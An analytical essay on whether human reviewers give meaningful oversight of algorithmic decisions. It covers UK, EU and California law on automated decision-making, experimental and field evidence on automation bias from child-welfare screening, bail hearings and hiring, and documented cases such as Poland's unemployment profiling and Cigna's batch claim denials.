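Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. The new Articles 22A to 22D came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In the EU, the requirement that human involvement be meaningful comes from the regulators' guidelines rather than the text of Article 22.

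The larger change is that organisations may now generally take solely automated decisions about people if they provide safeguards. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C requires an organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore, with Parliament's approval, declare a particular kind of quick check meaningful.

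An official who follows a recommendation after a meaningful review owes the claimant none of the safeguards in Article 22C. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) looks for protection in the ordinary law on how public authorities make decisions. (He is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) He relies on a 1970s dispute about grammar schools.

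The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective schools with comprehensive ones. After an election, the new council decided to keep the selective schools, which meant selecting pupils in very little time while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to go back to the earlier plan, but the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably without their help.

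Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation has a similar duty to inquire. The official must check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the claimant's case. How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. At the imaginary agency, an official who refused payments mainly because of a flag, without asking how often the flags were right, would not know that four in five were wrong.

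The main difficulty is that courts give authorities a lot of discretion. Samiul Huq acknowledges later rulings under which a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies on that system. That seems right when an agency has done no testing, but it is less clear that the standard would catch poor testing. The Department for Work and Pensions assessed its advances model by counting staff refusals as correct referrals, and a court might well decide that a reasonable authority could have thought this sufficient.

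An earlier case gives the argument some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked each match before the police approached anyone, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software. The ruling rested on public bodies' duty to consider equality rather than on Tameside, but it shows that a court can require an authority to examine its system even when a human reviews every output.

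A claimant who wants to enforce either duty has to know that a system was involved and bring a court case. DWP staff do not learn that a model sent them a case, so they are unlikely to tell a refused claimant.

### The AI Act regulates assistance too

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies less on the word "solely". Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, that score people's creditworthiness or that select job applicants. A system on the list can be high-risk even if a human makes every final decision.

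Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

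Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives someone seriously affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", so it still applies when an official signs the decision.

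These articles would help the man who was in hospital more than Article 22 does. They require the housing office to give the official both authority and support, and they entitle him to an explanation even if she, rather than the system, made the decision. But they don't require her to catch any particular share of errors, and an overseer who can override a system may hardly ever do so.

The Act also exempts a listed system from its high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human's assessment. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most software that scores individuals should remain subject to those rules.

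The high-risk duties for systems on the list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't use it much earlier.

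### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The existing Article 22 begins with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and makes exceptions for contract, law and consent. The proposed version states instead that an organisation may take such a decision only in those three situations.

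The new opening would make little difference by itself, since the list of exceptions is the same. The important change is to the exception for contracts. Under the regulators' guidelines, a company can't claim that automation is necessary if it has an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the Commission's text, a decision could instead be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank with enough staff to assess loan applications could then leave them all to software, as long as it offered human intervention afterwards.

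The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who represent the EU's regulators, objected in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both objected to the Commission's proposed move away from a general ban. Supporters of the Commission's text can answer that the present rule leaves companies unsure when automation is necessary, and that a customer may prefer an instant answer with a right of review to waiting a week for a clerk.

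The member states mostly sided with the critics in their spring drafts. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note from April, says the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft of 21 May, again starts from the person's right. But both keep part of the Commission's idea in recital 38, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the article. Under that recital, automation can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to take the decision, which loosens the exception that matters most to companies.

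In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) did not include Article 22 among the simplifications that remained in the presidency's text. The governments agreed their negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article by Tomas Rudl for the German news site netzpolitik.org, and the two institutions will then negotiate. The Council will negotiate from its October position, and the spring drafts show only which way it was moving on Article 22. The present article remains the law until an agreed text takes effect.

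### California defines the reviewer

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most detailed definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions apply to businesses, not government agencies, and cover important decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making have until January 2027 to comply.

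The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business generally has to give people notice, a way to opt out and, on request, information about how the technology reached its result. It can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision.

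An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, for instance by producing a score that the human used as a key factor. The regulator dropped this provision after businesses objected. The rules therefore do not cover a lender whose employees rely heavily on a score but analyse it and can depart from it.

California legislators have tried to regulate employers' heavy reliance on automated systems. SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and examine other relevant information. Legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 947. A rule that applies to primary reliance is harder to avoid than one that applies only to sole reliance, because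 the employer still has duties after adding a reviewer. But an investigator would still have to work out how much a manager had relied on the software.

### What a reviewer removes

The European, British and Californian privacy rules differ in what they allow, but a sufficiently involved human takes a decision outside all of them.

| Rules | Enough human involvement | What the person no longer gets |
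|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with authority and competence who considers all the relevant data | The ban, its safeguards and the guaranteed explanation |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| California's privacy rules | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Notice, the opt-out and information about how the technology worked |

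It is reasonable for the law to distinguish automated decisions from those people make with the help of software. Almost every office uses software, and a law that treated all such decisions as automated would burden officials who had carefully considered a case. Other rules also apply to human decisions. If a DWP employee refuses a claim, the claimant can appeal whether or not a model was involved, and an employee dismissed by a manager may have a claim for unfair dismissal.

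People lose all of these rights once the law counts a decision as human, even though software can influence human decisions to varying degrees. A decision may count as human whether the official follows the software in 95 cases out of 100 or barely looks at it. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap in protection in the EU when a score comes from another company, and the AI Act should narrow it further from December 2027, but neither helps British claimants.

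An institution can also choose whether its decisions count as solely automated, and adding a reviewer may cost less than providing the safeguards those decisions require. If the imaginary agency had an employee spend three minutes on each of its 5,000 flags, the reviews would take 250 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's work. If a court accepted those three minutes as meaningful review, the 4,000 people flagged by mistake would lose the rights that come with a solely automated decision, even if the employee caught none of the mistakes.

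## Can reviewers correct the machine?

Even if a court accepts three minutes per flag as meaningful review, the review protects nobody if the employee catches no mistakes. Legislators who require human review generally expect reviewers to notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts that expectation. But some researchers have found reviewers who did catch the software's errors, which raises the question of what those reviewers had that others lacked.

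To correct a machine, a reviewer has to override a larger share of its wrong outputs than of its right ones. A reviewer who overrides a fifth of all outputs at random may look independent, but the remaining flags are no more reliable than before.

### What review does to 5,000 flags

At the imaginary benefits agency, the model flags 5,000 of 100,000 claimants, and 4,000 of those flags are wrong. The table shows the errors that would remain after different reviewers checked the flags.

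| Reviewer | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | Share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Clears 20% of all flags at random | 3,200 | 800 | 20% |
| Clears 30% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 2,800 | 900 | 24% |
| Clears 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 1,600 | 900 | 36% |

With a and b again standing for the shares of wrong and right flags that the reviewer clears,

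right flags per wrong flag after review = right flags per wrong flag before × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)

For the reviewer in the third row, this gives 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.32 right flags for each wrong one. With b still at 10%, a reviewer would have to clear 77.5% of the wrong flags for half of the remaining flags to be right.

The reviewer in the third row still does a lot of good by clearing 1,200 wrongly flagged people. At ten minutes a file, the work takes about 833 hours, or 42 minutes for each person rightly cleared. The reviewer also lets 100 wrong payments through and leaves 2,800 people wrongly flagged. The reviewer never sees the 1,000 wrong payments that the model missed.

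The agency can't calculate a and b from its own records because it doesn't know which flags are wrong. It knows only that the reviewer overrode 1,300 of 5,000 flags, or 26%, and someone overriding flags at random could produce the same figure. Researchers therefore need an independent way to tell where the software went wrong. They have used laboratory tasks with known answers, a computer fault that was discovered later, and courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random.

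### Too much trust and too little

Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task and provided some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it did not announce. They also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations even when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. People without the aid monitored the instruments better.

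Both errors are forms of automation bias, and both have counterparts at a benefits office. An employee who refuses a payment because of a wrong flag, even though a payslip in the file explains it, commits an error of commission. The 1,000 missed cases resemble errors of omission, but the agency's procedure causes them, and employees could not prevent them by being more alert. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

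People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. If that pattern holds, an official checking whether a claim is false is more likely to trust the software too much, and a judge predicting whether a defendant will return to court is more likely to trust it too little.

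Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in 2019 in which people recruited online used risk scores to make predictions about criminal defendants. The scores made their predictions more accurate, but the participants were bad at judging when a score was wrong, and they usually departed from it in the wrong cases. They also responded to the scores differently for black and white defendants. The participants were not judges and were not deciding real cases, so the experiments are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how courts perform it.

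The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pools 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better or when the task involved making decisions.

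These averages measure two different effects. Staff who are given a machine's score usually do better than staff without one, which matters to an office deciding whether to provide scores. A legislator deciding whether to require a reviewer needs to know whether the machine does better with a person than without, and the record on that is much worse. Supporters of human review sometimes cite the gains staff make with a machine as evidence that reviewers improve the machine's decisions.

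### Call screeners and faulty scores

The best evidence of reviewers catching errors comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a county hotline, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about everyone in the case. If the score for the child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen displayed a notice that an investigation was mandatory, and only a supervisor could waive it.

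For some time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, often by returning a zero where the family had a record. Most of the scores were close to the correct values, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the score was introduced, leaving out those in which the worker had no choice.

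The workers did use the score. They investigated about 45% of referrals before and after, but changed which ones they investigated. They investigated 71% of the cases that met the correct criteria for mandatory investigation, up from 58%.

Call workers also resisted the score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real trouble. Call workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

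The mandatory label allows a rough comparison with the imaginary agency. Workers overrode the label in 43% of the cases where it appeared by mistake and in 34% of all the cases where it appeared, so they must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time. A benefits reviewer who cleared 43% of wrong flags and 34% of correct ones would raise the share of flags that were correct from 20% to about 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to the call workers, since the county did not expect them to follow the score every time, and a high risk score can be correct without making an investigation worthwhile that day.

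A correctly calculated score can still be a wrong forecast. The workers showed that they could notice when the software had the wrong facts about a family, but the fault provided no evidence on the harder question of whether they could spot such forecasts.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, come closer to measuring what happens to children. In their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, some child protection workers had access to an algorithm while deciding which cases to investigate. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The workers' discussion notes suggest that the algorithm led them to focus on information that complemented it rather than simply copy its answer.

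The trial compares workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not. To find out whether the workers added anything to the algorithm, Grimon and Mills had to simulate full automation. They estimate that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and more equitable than the algorithm alone. This is encouraging for human review, though a simulation is weaker evidence than the trial.

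### Judges who overrule the score

The largest body of evidence against human review concerns bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

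A judge may override a recommendation merely because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, which would say nothing about her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 defendants out of 100, they work out what would have happened had the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest scores. The measure is

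difference = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. If the difference is above zero, the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

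On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator monitoring override rates would not have noticed a difference. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the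 skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

A policy that let only the best judges overrule the algorithm would be hard to apply, because even with three and a half years of data, most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, according to their paper, *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the assessment's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and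 that following them automatically would generally have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide.

The two courts used different tools, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The researchers also counted errors differently. The Wisconsin analysis evaluates the recommendations as they were made, so a tool that recommends cash bail too readily scores badly. Angelova and colleagues set aside how harsh the algorithm is and test only whether it ranks defendants in the right order. An algorithm could rank people better than a judge and still have a badly set threshold, and the remedy would then be to move the threshold.

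### Whose errors reviewers correct

A reviewer can reduce the total number of errors and still correct them mainly for people they sympathise with. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

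The third experiment, the only one of the three with a sample of officials, tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more cautious. That is plausible, but the experiments still provide no evidence of selective adherence among officials, and it is unclear how long such caution lasts.

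The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a closer test of lawmakers' hope that a reviewer will stop a biased system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

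Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people relied on the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. This preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

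The participants' own preferences also influenced their decisions, but no more with an AI than without one. This counts against the worry that prejudiced people use AI advice to discriminate more effectively. It also means that the reviewers added their own biases to the machine's and removed little of either.

These reviewers had a reason to go along with the generic model, because they earned more for picking strong performers and the model was more accurate on the data used to build it. Many employers and lenders also pay for performance, so their reviewers may have the same incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers who think this way will correct discrimination only if their employer wants them to.

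Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scores shortlists on gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer. The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose among those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, and candidates they found through their own searches scored 0.813. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for other candidates. Unlike the participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they could look beyond the options the software gave them.

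### What the reviewer knows

Four conditions account for much of the disagreement among these studies: whether reviewers have information the machine lacks, how much time they have, whether they learn about their past mistakes, and what consequences they face for disagreeing with the machine. None of the studies varied all four, so this explanation is partly guesswork.

The information reviewers have seems to matter most. The call workers in Allegheny County had heard the caller and could look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would do as well. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw only the attributes the generic model relied on. They could have rejected a recommendation as unfair, but they had no extra facts that might show it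 was inaccurate.

Extra information helps reviewers only if it bears on the question they have to decide. The bail judges had descriptions of the charges and sometimes a pretrial officer's concerns, none of which the algorithm used, and most of them made worse decisions with this information. A payslip can settle whether a claimant declared her wages, but no document can settle whether a defendant will turn up in court. This is a reason to expect more from reviewers of benefit payments than from bail judges, provided the reviewers can get the payslip.

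Language models may reduce this advantage. If the software has already processed every document in the file, an official who reads the same file gets no extra information from it, though they may understand a document better. The surest way for the official to add something is to go outside the file, for instance by telephoning the claimant, and that takes time.

### Time and feedback

The evidence on how time affects reviewers is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too heavily on decision aids. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. Nobody has shown that these judges would do better if they had half an hour.

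In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops where they asked experts in psychology and computer science to check a language model's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of mistake the model tended to make, or concentrated on borderline grades, and were happier with the results. The workshops did not measure how many errors the experts caught.

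At 15 seconds a file, the imaginary agency could review its 5,000 flags in 21 hours instead of 833. An official might well spot a misspelled name in 15 seconds, but not an unusual pattern of earnings.

Reviewers get little feedback in most of this work, and what they get tends to be one-sided. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous defendant he released, but never finds out that a defendant he detained was harmless. A benefits official who refuses an honest claimant learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result. The less skilled bail judges responded to the wrong events, such as an arrest in somebody else's case. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

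People cannot always see the patterns in their own decisions. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, which found that judges used their discretion differently for defendants of different races who had the same risk score. Researchers found this only by analysing the sentences in bulk, because nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess.

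An agency could produce its own feedback by slipping cases whose answers it already knows into reviewers' work. Airports test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. With a few hundred such cases, the benefits agency could estimate a and b for its reviewers as a group and tell them which kinds of flag they were getting wrong. It would first have to investigate those cases thoroughly enough to be sure of the answers.

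### The cost of disagreeing

Officials may be more exposed to blame when they depart from a recommendation than when they depart from a score alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically by having people treat the recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. For example, a judge may be reluctant to release a defendant whom the software labels high-risk, even if she disagrees with the label.

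In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began recommending that judges not demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the state did not change how it calculated risk. If judges responded only to information about risk, the recommendation should have had no effect.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no new recommendation. The law increased lenient decisions by about 50%. Part of that increase may have come from the law making judges look at risk levels they had not looked at before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for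 people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges can hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges because the legislature would take some of the blame if a defendant recommended for release under the law went on to commit a crime. In Kentucky this made judges more lenient, but a fraud flag protects officials who refuse claims. They can point to the flag, while an official who pays a flagged claimant has to defend the decision alone if the claim turns out to be false.

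The cover benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the gap arose because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, perhaps because they expected less political protection from it. This differs from selective adherence, in which one person treats the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns, but it also leads to unequal treatment under identical recommendations.

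Reviewers sometimes override software even when doing so takes an extra step. The call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override the mandatory label, and they still overrode it in a third of cases. What reviewers have to answer for probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people socially accountable reduced automation bias. Requiring a written reason for every decision gives staff a motive to read the file, but requiring one only when they depart from the software gives them a motive to agree with it.

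### Changing what appears on the screen

Designers have tried to improve review by changing how they present an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion without thought. In their experiment, 199 people had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some made their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation.

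People disliked the designs that helped them most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an agency might see less improvement among the staff who need it most. Choosing an ingredient is very different from deciding whether to stop somebody's benefits, although in either setting it is easy to try making a judgement before seeing the advice.

Explanations help reviewers less than their popularity with lawmakers suggests. Lumbroso reviews experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Some of the same researchers later traced the problem to the form of the explanation. Displays of how much each feature contributed gave readers nothing to check, while examples of similar cases helped them make better decisions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment used the first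 kind of display, with plus and minus signs beside each attribute, which may partly explain why the explanations did so little to make participants more selective about which advice they followed.

The same thing happens with language models. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that Lumbroso also cites, explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Sources that readers could check helped, as did inconsistencies that they could notice. A benefits official would therefore do better with a note that the payslip shows £412 and the claim shows £214 than with a fluent paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious. The official can compare the two documents in seconds and may find that the software misread one of them.

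Such a note also directs the official's attention, and the official may stop looking once it explains the discrepancy. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise this trade-off in Allegheny County, where the screen showed only a number. If it had also shown the inputs, workers might have discovered the computer fault. They might equally have trusted those inputs and never opened the original records, where they found the correct facts.

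Hiding the model's advice entirely is difficult. If only flagged cases reach an official, the official can infer that the model flagged every file that arrives. The random cases that the Department for Work and Pensions mixes in can disguise this, but only if there are enough of them to make a suspicious official doubt that the next file was flagged. Each random case also takes as long to review as a flagged one.

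## Where the human stood in documented cases

Call workers in Allegheny County overrode the software's mandatory label in about a third of cases. Clerks in Polish job centres could also override a computer's classification of unemployed people, but according to early figures they did so in just under one case in a hundred. In other systems, people signed refusals in batches, saw a flag without the reason for it, or became involved only if someone appealed. Most of these systems became known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often human review works, but better evidence of what the people in each position could see and change.

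### Clerks who could change the result

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. When someone registered, the job centre recorded eight of the profile's 24 items, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. An employee then interviewed the person at a computer to complete the other 16. The questions sounded open, but the employee had to match each reply to a list, and the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the final score placed the person in one of three profiles.

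The profile determined what help the person could apply for. According to Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, for people likely to find work soon, and 65% were in profile II, for people who needed help and seemed likely to benefit from it. The other 33% were in profile III, for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. Job centres had little to offer this last group, so the software in effect shut a third of the unemployed out of most programmes.

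Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's profile. They rarely refused, according to AlgorithmWatch, because most had no time to consider the decision in detail and they feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody questioned it later. But the override rate probably understates their influence, because clerks also chose which of the 22 answers to record. Staff sometimes adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person, and a clerk who understood the scoring could do that without overriding the profile.

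The unemployed person had much less influence. The law gave people no right to learn how the computer had classified them, to challenge the result or to demand that a human reconsider it. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the labour ministry also advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its standard answers because it worried that people would manipulate their profiles.

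Clerks had little say in the scoring rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply and found differences too large to be side effects of turning legal text into code. In Poland, the ministry and the employment service made many of these choices themselves, out of public view, although other scholars had expected such power to go to programmers and data analysts. Local governments had run the job centres since 2000, so the ministry could not simply give them orders, but it could propose laws and develop the centres' software.

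The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom of information law, but had to go to court for some of the details. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work.

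The Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official, challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in an act which data the profiling could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The profiling ended in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*. The ruling concerned who could authorise the data, and did not require anyone to answer to the people in profile III. Parliament might well have satisfied the Tribunal by copying the same 24 items into an act.

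### Doctors who signed in batches

Polish clerks met the people they classified, whereas doctors who review claims for American health insurers usually work from records. Many states require a review by a company doctor before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an insurer whose plans cover 18 million people, were refusing claims without opening the records.

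Cigna's PXDX system checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software flags the claim, and a doctor signs the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A single doctor refused 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed.

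The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a class action against Cigna repeats these totals but cites ProPublica as their source, so it adds no independent evidence.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. The company said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. A spokesperson told Becker's, for its article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that Cigna "categorically" disagreed with the description of its process.

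Part of Cigna's answer is compatible with the report, because a list used to approve matching claims automatically also identifies those that don't match. The dispute is about what happens to the non-matching claims, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the figures in an internal spreadsheet represented refusals.

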